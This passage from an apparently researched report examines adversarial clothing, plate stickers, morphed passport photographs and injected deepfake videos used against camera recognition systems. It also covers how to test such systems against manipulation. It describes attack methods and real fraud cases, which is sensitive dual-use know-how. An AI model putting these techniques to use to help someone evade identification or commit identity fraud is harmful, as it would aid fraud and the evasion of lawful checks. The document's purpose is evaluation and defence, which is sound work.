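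The project's 31.7 million tests were digital, and their number reflects the length of the search, not how well the patterns work. According to hamradio.my, patterns covering a whole garment hid the wearer from the commercial cameras' detector in 148 of 240 simulated trials (61.7%). At that rate, a detector that examined five independent pictures would find the person at least once about 91% of the time.

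Unlike the car trial, the project's digital tests included a comparison with a solid black garment covering the same area. The project subtracts that garment's score from the pattern's, to exclude the effect of merely hiding the body. But simulation leaves out much of what happens to real clothes. Folds distort the pattern, distance blurs it, and ordinary ink does not hide body heat from a thermal camera.

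Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera companies cannot train their models on them, according to Fast Company Middle East. This is sensible if the patterns work, but it also means outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. He has a financial interest too, as his crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothes had raised $194,103 by 4 September against a goal of $5,000.

### Benn Jordan's clear sticker

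The journalist Benn Jordan demonstrated a less conspicuous approach, a clear sticker for the plate itself. According to Carscoops, people could still read the plate, but the sticker disrupted the software that finds and reads the characters. The campaign group DeFlockILM makes a stronger claim in the title of its page, *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026).

Carscoops does not name the software in Jordan's demonstration or report that the car was driven past a Flock camera. It is plausible that the sticker works, since the patterned metal plates that Yang and colleagues made also changed the plate's surface and greatly reduced detection by the researchers' own software. But a demonstration against one reader would not show that the sticker works on Flock's. A fair test would use the same car and plate with the computed sticker, a plain clear sticker and no sticker, by day and at night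 under the camera's own lamp. The plain sticker is needed because any film over a reflective plate, even one without a computed pattern, could change how the plate reflects the lamp's light.

### Clothing that hides people from detectors

Patterned clothing has a longer record. KU Leuven researchers described a printed patch in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm*. A 2020 T-shirt hid people 52% to 63% of the time in physical tests, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems’ blind spots*.

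Recent patterns do much better in digital tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested patches against seven detectors on two public image collections. It measured mean average precision, a score that is 100% when a detector finds every target accurately with no false alarms. At their most effective, the patches reduced the score to 6.95% on one collection and 0.40% on the other. Because the tests were digital, these scores do not show how likely a person wearing such a patch is to get past a shop's camera.

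Tests on finished products are rarer and mostly informal. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer walked in front of an off-the-shelf AI camera, first without protective clothing and then in each product. Patterned clothes from two brands hid the reviewer from the camera. A pair of reflective glasses did not, though they stopped an iPhone from recognising the reviewer's face. This is evidence that some patterns work on a consumer camera, but it comes from one person and one camera. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) gives another eyewitness account, of a demonstration of Simon Weckert's patterned shirt.

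A dispute over clothes by the Italian label Cap_able shows why it matters which software a pattern is meant to fool. The designers had tested their garments with YOLO, a family of object detectors. NtechLab, a face-recognition company, then ran its own software on the designers' demonstration videos and reported that it had detected every face, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. Both results can be right, because a jumper may confuse software that detects whole people without affecting software that detects uncovered faces.

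### Privacy and the case against hiding

The designers' argument rests partly on objections to surveillance, whether or not the clothes work. Swearingen says he wants to let people "opt out of being tracked", and that he felt uneasy about attending a protest where cameras might follow participants. Cap_able's co-founder Rachele Didero warned that misuse of recognition cameras could restrict freedom of expression, association and movement. Schappert (2026), in *Fighting Flock*, connects the experiments with the growing backlash against the company. Some wearers may consider a patterned shirt a worthwhile protest even if it doesn't fool any cameras.

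Adversarial clothing is not a safe way to avoid identification. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) raises the concern that such clothing is mostly "security theater", which makes people feel protected without protecting them, and argues that nobody should trust it without serious testing. NtechLab's reply supports that concern, but NtechLab is a vendor that chose its own test, so it also has an interest in the result.

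Police defend the cameras as a way to find stolen cars, as in Los Angeles, and wanted or missing people. A wrap that worked for a protester would work equally well for a car thief. If the wrap failed, the protester would be worse off than in an ordinary car, because Flock's system also records visible features such as colour and decals. Once one camera had detected the car, its pattern would be easier to search for than almost any other feature except the plate.

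## Deceiving face recognition with disguises, merged photographs and false video

Patterned clothes do little against software that compares faces. A face comparison uses two pictures, one from a camera and one on file, and attackers have tampered with both. They have held screens up to the camera, replaced its feed with prepared video, and put photographs merged from two faces into genuine passports. Most documented cases come from borders and online identity checks. Software now detects some of these attacks reliably but performs much worse on unfamiliar ones.

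### Scores, thresholds and two different aims

A common way to compare the lists of numbers that face-matching software computes from two faces, *a* and *b*, is to treat them as arrows and measure how closely they point in the same direction:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The similarity score *s* is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

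Avoiding a match, which NIST calls evasion, is usually easier than impersonating someone. Suppose the threshold for a match is 0.60, and a wanted man's face scores 0.85 against his own picture on the watch list and 0.10 against a stranger's passport photograph. He can avoid an alert with any change to his face that lowers the first score by just over 0.25. To use the stranger's passport, he has to raise the second score by 0.50, and only changes that make him look more like that stranger will help. But failed evasion can have worse consequences. A wanted man may learn that his disguise has failed only when officers stop him, while someone attacking a bank's app can often try again from home.

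Scores from different face recognition products are not comparable, so an operator can't copy a threshold from one to another. In NIST slides on twins and sisters, one company's software gave a pair of faces a score of 9,397.47, and another's gave the same pair 0.6268. Both products wrongly reported a match. Two unrelated people would reach such scores less than once in two million comparisons, but a close relative may pass without any manipulation.

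### Disguises and screens in front of the camera

In a presentation attack, the camera works properly and accurately records a fake face, such as a printed photograph, an image on a tablet or a silicone mask. The stored picture usually contains evidence of the attack.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs has encountered such attacks in an app that lets travellers apply for permission to visit using their own phones. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes applications in which the "live" face was really a picture on a monitor or poster, sometimes an altered one. Images taken from monitors showed reflections, computer icons and moiré, the wavy lines that appear when a camera photographs a screen's pixels. The department suspects that in most cases travel agents were submitting applications for paying clients. In some of these cases, the agent may have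 faked only the client's presence, not their identity. Prince gives no totals, so these cases don't show how common such attacks are.

Patterned spectacles are known mainly from laboratory experiments. Researchers print a computed pattern on the frames so that a particular model fails to recognise the wearer or identifies them as someone else. The experiments show a real weakness in the models, but a fraudster who can pass a check by holding up a screen has little reason to make such frames, and none of the official cases described here involved them.

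### One passport photograph for two people

A merged photograph, or morph, blends two faces into one picture. If a passport office accepts it, the office issues a genuine passport that both people can use. The border camera and matching software are working correctly when they accept either person, because the false element is the picture on file.

The similarity formula shows why this can work. In an idealised case, the merged picture's numbers lie exactly halfway between those of the two people. If each person's list has the same length and the two people score *s* against each other, the merged picture's score against either of them is:

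$$s_m = \sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

Two strangers who score 0.10 against each other would each score about 0.74 against the merged picture, well above the threshold of 0.60. Two people who look somewhat alike, with a score of 0.30, would each reach 0.81. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would stop the strangers, but it would also reject an honest traveller whose ten-year-old photograph now scores 0.70.

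Real software does not average faces this neatly, but it has the same difficulty. In May 2026 NIST's Mei Ngan showed that leading developers' face matchers had become much better at recognising people over seven years but little or no less vulnerable to merged photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. A matcher that can recognise someone despite ageing and poor lighting may also accept a merged photograph that only partly resembles them.

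In a 2018 political stunt, German activists showed that a passport office could miss a merged photograph. Busch (2022), in *Face Image Morphing*, reports that they merged a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, and used the picture to obtain an authentic German passport.

The strongest criminal evidence comes from Slovenia. Busch cites a September 2021 police report of more than 40 cases in 12 months at Ljubljana airport. A professional smuggling service was moving Albanian citizens with Slovenian passports to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. The scheme seems to have come to light in 2020, when officers caught several passengers on one flight, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*. The passengers had already passed through automated gates when an alert Polish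 border guard caught one of them. Each had paid between €15,000 and €30,000.

Other agencies have found far fewer. The European research project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, and about half had never found a merged photograph, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. The rest had found between one and five, mostly through human inspection. These counts are a poor guide to how many merged photographs are in circulation, because an agency without detection software finds only those its staff notice. Slovenia's higher count may be due to one busy smuggling service, a more thorough search once the police knew of it, or both.

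Merging photographs can leave traces around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, or uneven skin texture. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance for passport and border agencies, also advises examiners to compare scars, moles and ears with those in a trusted picture. A missing scar does not prove that the photograph was merged, because the injury may be more recent than the photograph. The picture file may record an editing program or an implausible date, although a careful attacker would remove such details. Retouching the picture, or printing and scanning it, can also remove the visible traces.

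### False video that bypasses the camera

An injection attack sends a prepared picture or video to the system in place of the camera's output. The picture or video may show no screen edge or moiré, because nobody has photographed a screen.

The best-documented case is a Chinese tax fraud. Two suspects, surnamed Wu and Zhou, bought high-definition photographs and personal details on the black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. A modified phone, with its camera off, sent the videos to a government identity platform. The platform accepted them as live people, which allowed a shell company to issue false tax invoices. The account comes from Shanghai prosecutors and a state newspaper.

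The invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan (about $76 million), which is not the amount of tax lost or the profit the two men made. Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that the court jailed both and imposed fines of up to 70,000 yuan. In a newspaper report on the prosecutors' briefing, 袁 (2021) adds that the offenders used the same method to help other people pass face checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping, so the weakness was not confined to one tax platform. The offenders controlled the phone that supplied the picture, so they did not need to break into the government's servers, although headlines called this hacking.

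The case also showed the limits of asking users to blink or nod, which defeats a still photograph but not a video that already contains the movement. An unpredictable request is harder to prepare for, though software that animates a face on demand weakens that protection too.

More recent Chinese cases suggest that such fraud has become an organised trade. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a database of AI incidents, but its summaries are machine-written and so are weaker evidence than the prosecutors' account. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought personal data on 1.95 million people, entered 23 accounts on a financial platform and stole 15,996 yuan. He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. In Qingdao, police broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 false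 face videos for fraudsters, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). Some of those videos may have failed. Face-swapped videos are also not always injected, since a fraudster can play one on a screen in front of a camera.

Investigators who suspect an injection have to look beyond a single picture. In the tax fraud, the phone's camera never started, so a record of its activity would have contradicted the video. Details repeated across pictures can be just as revealing. Prince describes Australian applications sent from emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. Different travellers' features appeared to have been merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Each picture might pass alone, but a reviewer who saw several together would notice the shirt. Prince suspects the faces were merged using AI but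 says the department cannot be certain without knowing how the pictures were produced.

### How well software detects presentation attacks

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test presentation-attack detection. It defines two error rates, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks accepted as genuine}}{\text{all attacks}} \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine attempts rejected as attacks}}{\text{all genuine attempts}}$$

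Making the detector stricter lowers the share of attacks it accepts but raises the share of genuine users it rejects. Software that rejected everyone would accept no attacks, so neither rate means much without the other.

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST, using about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. They kept several attack types secret so developers could not tune their software to them. The table gives the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when it wrongly rejected 1% of genuine pictures. The best algorithm differed from row to row and often between the two columns, so no single product achieved all these results.

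| Attack | Missed when testing for impersonation | Missed when testing for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Printed photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

Even the zero miss rates are uncertain, because the test included only 207 pictures of silicone masks. An algorithm that misses 1% of such pictures would still have about a one-in-eight chance of catching all 207. Errors also rose for every algorithm when the edges of the photograph or tablet were out of view, which suggests that some of the software partly relied on those edges.

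The results in the evasion column matter more to police, and they are clearly worse. Both tests used the same 619 pictures of type 4, but the best evasion detector missed 62% of them and the best impersonation detector missed 13%. Part of the gap may arise because fewer algorithms, only 27, attempted the evasion test. Ngan and colleagues found that many algorithms did better with video than with a still, and that combining the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm in every impersonation category.

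NIST's test covered software that analyses stored pictures without using special sensors or asking the user to do anything. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested products that interact with users. In an earlier round, two interactive systems and two passive ones stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median system missed 2% of screen and print attacks, but one missed 88%. Results also varied with the model of smartphone, so a buyer needs figures for the phones its users have.

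The department's newer round of tests, with results in 2026, again found wide differences between products, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of 18 systems accepted no attacks. But a good score in a presentation-attack test gives no assurance against injection, which Ngan and colleagues left out of their evaluation. Protecting the link between camera and software is a separate task.

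### How well software detects merged photographs

Some detectors examine only the suspect photograph and search for traces of blending. Others compare it with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that detectors working from a single picture generally missed more than 88% of merged photographs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of pictures made with the university's own merging methods. Most detectors also flagged the majority of printed and scanned photographs as merged, including genuine ones, which is a serious fault for an office that accepts applications by post.

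By August 2025, according to NIST, the best single-picture detectors could detect up to 100% of merged photographs at the same false-alarm rate, but only if their developers had trained them on examples from the software that made the picture. With unfamiliar software, the share could fall well below 40%. The best two-picture detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% across different merging programs. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading two-picture detector that caught about 72% with one false alarm per 100 genuine pictures.

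If 10,000 travellers a day passed through a set of gates and two of them carried merged photographs, that detector would flag about 100 honest travellers and one or both of the real cases. This is why Ngan suggests running such software in the background at first and investigating its flags afterwards. NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, compares detectors at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would cut the number of honest travellers flagged to about 30. The detector would also catch fewer merged photographs at that setting, so figures from the two settings are not directly comparable.

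Ngan and Grother advise agencies to choose the threshold according to their risk and the number of cases their staff can review. A passport office with little fraud might set a high threshold to avoid overloading its reviewers. An online service might set a low one if it can send everyone it flags to a nearby office for a new photograph.

When software flags an application, they recommend inspecting the picture and its file, then comparing it with earlier photographs of the applicant. Searching the whole passport database can also help. A genuine renewal should return the applicant's old pictures with very high scores, while a merged photograph may return two different people with somewhat lower scores. If doubts remain, the office should reject the application, keep the evidence and ask for a picture taken under supervision.

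At a border, officers can take a second, better picture of the traveller. Suppose the two border pictures score 0.90 against each other, but the passport photograph scores only 0.65 against the better one. If the passport is a year old and genuine passport photographs of that age normally score above 0.80, the low score is evidence of merging. If the passport is nine years old, ageing may explain the low score. Fingerprints or iris pictures stored in the passport offer a better test, because officials usually collect them in person.

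Ngan and Grother consider it more effective to keep merged photographs out of passports in the first place, by having a trusted person or machine take the picture. Germany has installed photo kiosks with presentation-attack detection in municipal offices, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. Taking pictures this way does not remove merged photographs from passports that are already valid, which may stay in use for years.

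### What changes when police scan a crowd

Travellers at a passport gate want the face comparison to succeed, so they look at the camera and try again if it fails, but people walking through a station do neither. According to MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology*, NIST's Patrick Grother says people who hide from the camera with sunglasses and caps are the hardest to identify, harder than those who merely ignore it. For a newer test of recognition in video, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST planned to include footage from more than 300 metres away, from steep camera angles and with several people in view.

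A police camera also makes more comparisons than a passport gate, because it compares each passer-by with the whole watch list rather than with one passport. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera, the list holds 10,000 faces, and each comparison has a one in ten million chance of a false match. The camera makes 500 million comparisons and produces about 50 false alerts. At the same setting, passport gates checking 50,000 travellers would make 50,000 comparisons, with almost no chance of a false match.

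Police may therefore need a higher threshold, which makes hiding easier. If distance and poor light have already reduced a wanted man's score from 0.85 to 0.75, and the threshold is 0.70 instead of 0.60, a cap that lowers his score by a little over 0.05 is enough to prevent a match. His main difficulty is that video contains many images of him, and one clear view of his face may be enough for an alert.

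Presentation-attack detection is less useful in crowd surveillance than in a banking app, because the system cannot prompt each person to blink. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would also wrongly flag about 500 people in a crowd of 50,000. Even a correct detection may not indicate an attempt to evade recognition, since NIST's evasion attacks included protective face masks, which many people wear for their health. A successful disguise produces no alert, and if the system discards faces that match nobody, investigators will have only ordinary video to check.

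## Testing a system's resistance to manipulation

Laboratories that test face recognition against masks and screens can follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. The British police standards for plate readers contain no comparable test. Their accuracy checks use passing traffic, so a manipulated plate appears only by chance. An operator has to drive a vehicle with such a plate past a camera to find out how the camera handles it.

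In a sound test, the tester defines the attacker and the harm, sets the pass criterion, measures the system's performance without manipulation, tries the manipulation on digital images, tries it physically on a closed site, and repeats the process after every software update.

### State the attacker and the harm

Testers can determine whether a camera can be fooled only if they first specify what the attacker can change, what they know about the system and what they want. The same camera could resist a driver who has a printed plate surround but no access to the camera and wants to pass a junction unrecorded, yet fail against someone who has obtained its recognition model and wants police to stop a neighbour's car.

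The harm determines which output to score:

| Harm | Output to score | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A car goes unrecorded | Detector | No entry in the log |
| A journey appears under the wrong plate | Final reading | Any wrong character |
| A wanted car passes unnoticed | Alert | No alert, although the plate is on the list |
| Police stop an innocent driver | Alert | An alert for the attacker's chosen plate |

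It is best to record all three outputs on every pass, even if only one decides the result, because a score based on alerts alone can miss false entries in the log. Suppose a pattern produces the chosen false plate on 10% of passes, and staff who check the pictures reject nine in ten of the resulting alerts. Only 1% of passes then lead to a wrongful stop, but the log still places the innocent car at the scene on 10% of passes.

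A plate-reader test should start with simple methods, such as tape and the ghost plates that police already find on the road, though testers tend to go straight to computed patterns. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), supports this with the example of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, and had not used optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, with methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

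The next choice is how much access to give the tester. In a white-box attack, the tester has the model's weights. A camera that withstands a competent white-box attack will probably withstand weaker attackers too, but a successful attack does not show that an outsider could do the same. Few operators have the weights, so this test usually needs the manufacturer's help.

Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques can find a working digital change with fewer than 1,000 queries. The job is easier if the system also returns confidence scores, because they show whether each change helped. Somebody who buys a second-hand camera or finds an online demonstration of the same software may be able to make thousands of queries, so the test should allow as many as a determined attacker could plausibly make.

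A tester who can't query the product has to compute patterns on other models and rely on them also fooling the camera. The tester should use several different models, because the failure of patterns from one model is only weak evidence that the camera resists manipulation.

### Fix the pass criterion before seeing any results

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have drafted a standard on using statistics to measure the robustness of neural networks. The draft, ISO/IEC (2025), requires an organisation to set its threshold before the assessment and to justify the choice in writing. Otherwise, a tester who finds a drop of seven percentage points could decide afterwards that eight was acceptable.

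A fixed plate reader might be considered resistant if a computed pattern lowers correct readings by no more than five percentage points compared with a harmless pattern, and if it reports the chosen false plate on fewer than 1% of passes. The operator has to decide whether these limits are right, since a car park that loses a few fees can accept more failures than a counter-terrorism unit.

Testers should specify whether the criterion is a fall in percentage points or a relative fall, because the two differ widely when the camera performs badly to begin with. From a starting rate of 40%, a 50% relative fall is only 20 percentage points.

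The test also has to cover what happens when the software detects that something is wrong. ISO/IEC accept that an organisation can achieve robustness partly through its procedures, for instance by handing an unusual input to a person. Logging a manipulated plate as "unread" and sending the picture for review is better than logging a wrong number with high confidence. The operator might reasonably count it as a partial success if someone does review the pictures.

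### Measure the unaltered system

Measuring the effect of manipulation requires an accurate measurement of how the system performs without it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy found that their open-source reader often failed to detect the plate even with no pattern around it, so they reported the fall in correct readings relative to the results without a pattern. A tester who had looked only at the pictures with the pattern would have blamed it for failures caused by distance or darkness.

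The baseline should come from the same car, plate, camera and site as the later tests. ISO/IEC recommend "minimal pairs", two inputs that differ only in the property under test. For a plate reader, that means photographing the car with and without the pattern from the same position, minutes apart. If all the plain passes are in the morning and all the patterned ones in the afternoon, the sunlight will differ as well as the pattern. Alternating the passes avoids this, and a random order is better still.

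The tester should also write down the software version, confidence threshold and camera settings, and make sure nobody changes them during the test.

### Test on digital images

Digital tests cost little, so testers can use them to eliminate weak patterns before printing any. The tester inserts the pattern into pictures saved by the camera, runs the recognition software on the original and altered versions, and compares the results. These pictures must not be the ones used to compute the pattern, because a pattern that works on those may fail on others.

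Each picture appears in a plain and a patterned version, and comparing the two answers for each picture gives much stronger evidence than treating the versions as separate samples. The pictures whose two answers differ are the most informative. Suppose the software reads 380 of 400 plain pictures correctly (95%) and 360 of the patterned ones (90%). If these were separate samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about seven times in 1,000. Now suppose 24 plates changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the pattern had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 24 to 4 would arise less than once in 5,000 tests.

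Tests should use the version of the software that runs on the camera. Manufacturers often reduce a model's numerical precision so that it fits on a small chip, and the ISO/IEC draft warns that such changes can affect robustness. Results from a full-precision copy on a laboratory server may therefore not apply to the camera.

A failed digital attack does not show that the camera is resistant, because the attack may have been weak. A pattern that works digitally may still fail when printed. In the printing experiment by Purnekar and colleagues, patterns lost much of their effect even on paper lying flat on a table.

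### Test physically on a closed site

Testers should run physical tests on private land, with the camera disconnected from the police database and the live watch list. On a public road, a successful impersonation could put a false reading into the national record or send officers after an innocent driver. To score alerts, testers can load a separate list of only test plates.

The distances and angles should match the camera's real position. It makes more sense to choose three distances within the zone where the camera normally takes pictures, and three positions across the lane, than to use a grid like the one in the Texas study. That grid had 90 ground positions in each kind of lighting and covered many views that a fixed camera will never have. The car should also move at normal traffic speeds if the site is long enough.

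The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* suggest testing in bright light at dawn, in bright light at dusk, on an overcast day and at night. These four conditions are also a sensible minimum for a manipulation test. The camera's own infrared lamp needs to be on, because a pattern that works in visible light may disappear under infrared.

Each condition needs three versions of the car: one with no pattern, one with the computed pattern, and one with a harmless pattern of the same size. The harmless pattern is a control that many published tests lack. It matches the computed pattern in position, inks, materials, and overall brightness in both visible and infrared light, but its arrangement is not computed. Suppose the camera reads 95% of plates with no pattern around them, 85% with the harmless pattern, and 60% with the computed one. Of the 35-point drop, 10 points come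 from the busy border around the plate and 25 from the computation.

These two effects need different remedies. If the harmless pattern does nearly all the damage, any decorative frame might do the same, and the manufacturer needs to improve ordinary recognition. If the computed pattern does much more damage, the software has a weakness that an attacker can search for. Making several harmless patterns helps, because a single one might be unusually confusing by chance.

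A second control checks whether the attack itself works. When a printed pattern fails against a commercial camera, the tester should run the same pictures through the model used to compute the pattern. If the pattern works on that model, it failed to transfer to the camera. If it fails there too, the print or the lighting may have spoiled it, and the tester learns very little about the camera.

### How many passes are enough

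Suppose the camera reads 95% of plates correctly with a harmless pattern, and the tester wants to detect a drop to 90%. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its level). The number of passes needed for each pattern is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

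Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of correct reading, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and 0.84 to the 80% power. With 0.95 and 0.90, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 passes. Smaller drops are much more expensive to detect:

| Drop to detect | Passes with each pattern |
|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | about 70 |
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 95% to 93% | about 2,200 |

These numbers apply to a single condition. Three distances, three positions and four kinds of lighting make 36 conditions. Testing each of three versions of the car with 430 passes in every condition would require 46,440 passes. At one pass every two minutes, that would take more than 190 eight-hour days.

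A smaller test would use 12 passes in each condition, or 432 for each version of the car, and take about 43 hours in total. This is enough to detect a five-point drop in the overall average. The tester should also check each condition separately, because a serious failure in one may barely change the average. If a pattern cut correct readings from 95% to 20% in one condition but had no effect in the other 35, the overall rate would fall by only about two points. In that condition, though, the camera would read about two of the 12 passes correctly instead of about 11, an obvious drop. Checking 36 conditions separately will also produce one or two apparent failures by chance, so the tester should make new passes in any suspicious condition before reporting a failure.

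The passes also have to be independent, and frames from a single pass are not. With *n* pictures in groups of *m*, and a correlation *ρ* between pictures in the same group, the number of independent pictures they are worth is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 430 pictures come from 43 passes and the correlation is 0.8, they give about as much information as 52 independent pictures. Counting passes instead of frames avoids overstating the sample size. A similar problem arises if every pass uses the same plate, because the result may not hold for other plates. The tester should use several plates with different characters and compute a separate pattern for each.

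A test that is too small can make a vulnerable camera look safe. Suppose the camera reads 409 of 430 plates with the harmless pattern and 396 of 430 with the computed one. The three-point difference is not statistically significant, but it would be careless to report that the pattern had no effect, because the plausible range runs from no drop to a drop of about six points. If the criterion allows a drop of up to five points, the camera has not yet met it, because the whole range should lie below the limit.

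A perfect score needs the same caution. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%, so a true rate near 1% is still barely plausible after 300 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Even a 1% rate can matter, because a driver with an impersonation pattern who passes ten cameras a day would put about three false entries into the log each month.

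### Attack the defence as well

Manufacturers may add a filter that detects adversarial patterns, or retrain the model to resist them. Testing such a defence only with existing patterns overstates how well it works, because those patterns were designed without knowledge of it. In an adaptive attack, the tester knows how the defence works and computes new patterns to get past it. A filter that catches 95 of 100 existing patterns might catch only 30 of 100 new ones. Both figures belong in the report, but the second better predicts how the filter will perform once attackers have learned about it.

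According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and others have then broken them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, an attack called Obfuscated Gradients defeated several defences that hid the gradient, the quantity an attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel.

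Rounding can make a gradient disappear. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and the standard attack has no direction to follow. The attack fails and the system appears robust, even though a slightly larger change still alters the answer. The 2018 researchers got a usable direction back by replacing such steps with smooth approximations when they calculated the gradient, which showed that the defences had made the search harder without removing the weakness.

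In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences and set out a method for designing adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence. They argued that anyone who proposes a defence should design such attacks against it, because withstanding a set of well-known attacks is not enough.

By March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues had identified only three classes of defence that held up. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the model's training pictures. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. The first two usually make the model less accurate on ordinary pictures, and formal verification is hard to apply to large networks. The guarantees cover only changes within the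 stated limit, which may exclude a sticker or surround that completely changes part of the picture.

A tester should repeat the ordinary accuracy test after adding any defence. Britain records 100 million reads a day, so a defence that lowered the read rate from 97% to 96% would add a million misreads a day.

A failed adaptive attack is good evidence that a system resists manipulation only if the tester made a serious attempt. If the tester allows unlimited changes to the picture, the attack should always succeed, because it could replace the plate entirely. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, and a longer search should do at least as well as a shorter one. If any of these checks fails, the attack probably contains a mistake and has not properly tested the defence.

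### Repeat after every software update

An update that changes the detector, the character reader or the confidence threshold can make an old result obsolete. The ISO/IEC draft requires that a re-evaluation reproduce the original tests. It leaves the frequency of routine monitoring to the operator's assessment of risk.

Repeating a 43-hour site test for every minor update would be excessive, so an operator can first run each new version on a fixed set of plain, harmless and patterned pictures. If the scores change by more than an agreed amount, the operator repeats the site test. A major update also calls for new patterns, since an old pattern may fail only because it was computed for the old model.

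Cloud-based systems are harder to test because the supplier may change the software without telling the customer. The contract should require notice of updates, and the log should record the software version that produced each reading. Running the same reference pictures through the system every night will reveal most unannounced changes, because identical software should normally give identical answers.

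### What official guidance requires

None of the main official documents obliges a police force to test its plate readers against deliberate manipulation.

| Document | Status | How it treats deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST catalogue (2025) | Voluntary guidance | Its main subject; says defences need adaptive attacks |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 (2021) | Technical report | Background on methods for assessing robustness |
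| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | International standard | Formal methods for proving robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025) | Draft standard | Says adversarial robustness "can be measured" |
| British police standards (2026) | Binding on connected agencies | Not among the required performance tests |

NIST's catalogue is the most useful of these for designing attacks, but it states that it creates no legal requirement. It also does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, so it cannot be used to set the pass criterion.

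The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks in general, not cameras specifically. ISO/IEC (2021) gives an overview of existing methods, and ISO/IEC (2023) explains how to choose and apply formal proofs. The 2025 draft is more relevant to testing plate readers. It requires organisations to identify and evaluate risks to robustness, and to test different disturbances both separately, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. For a camera, one such combination could be a patterned plate in rain.

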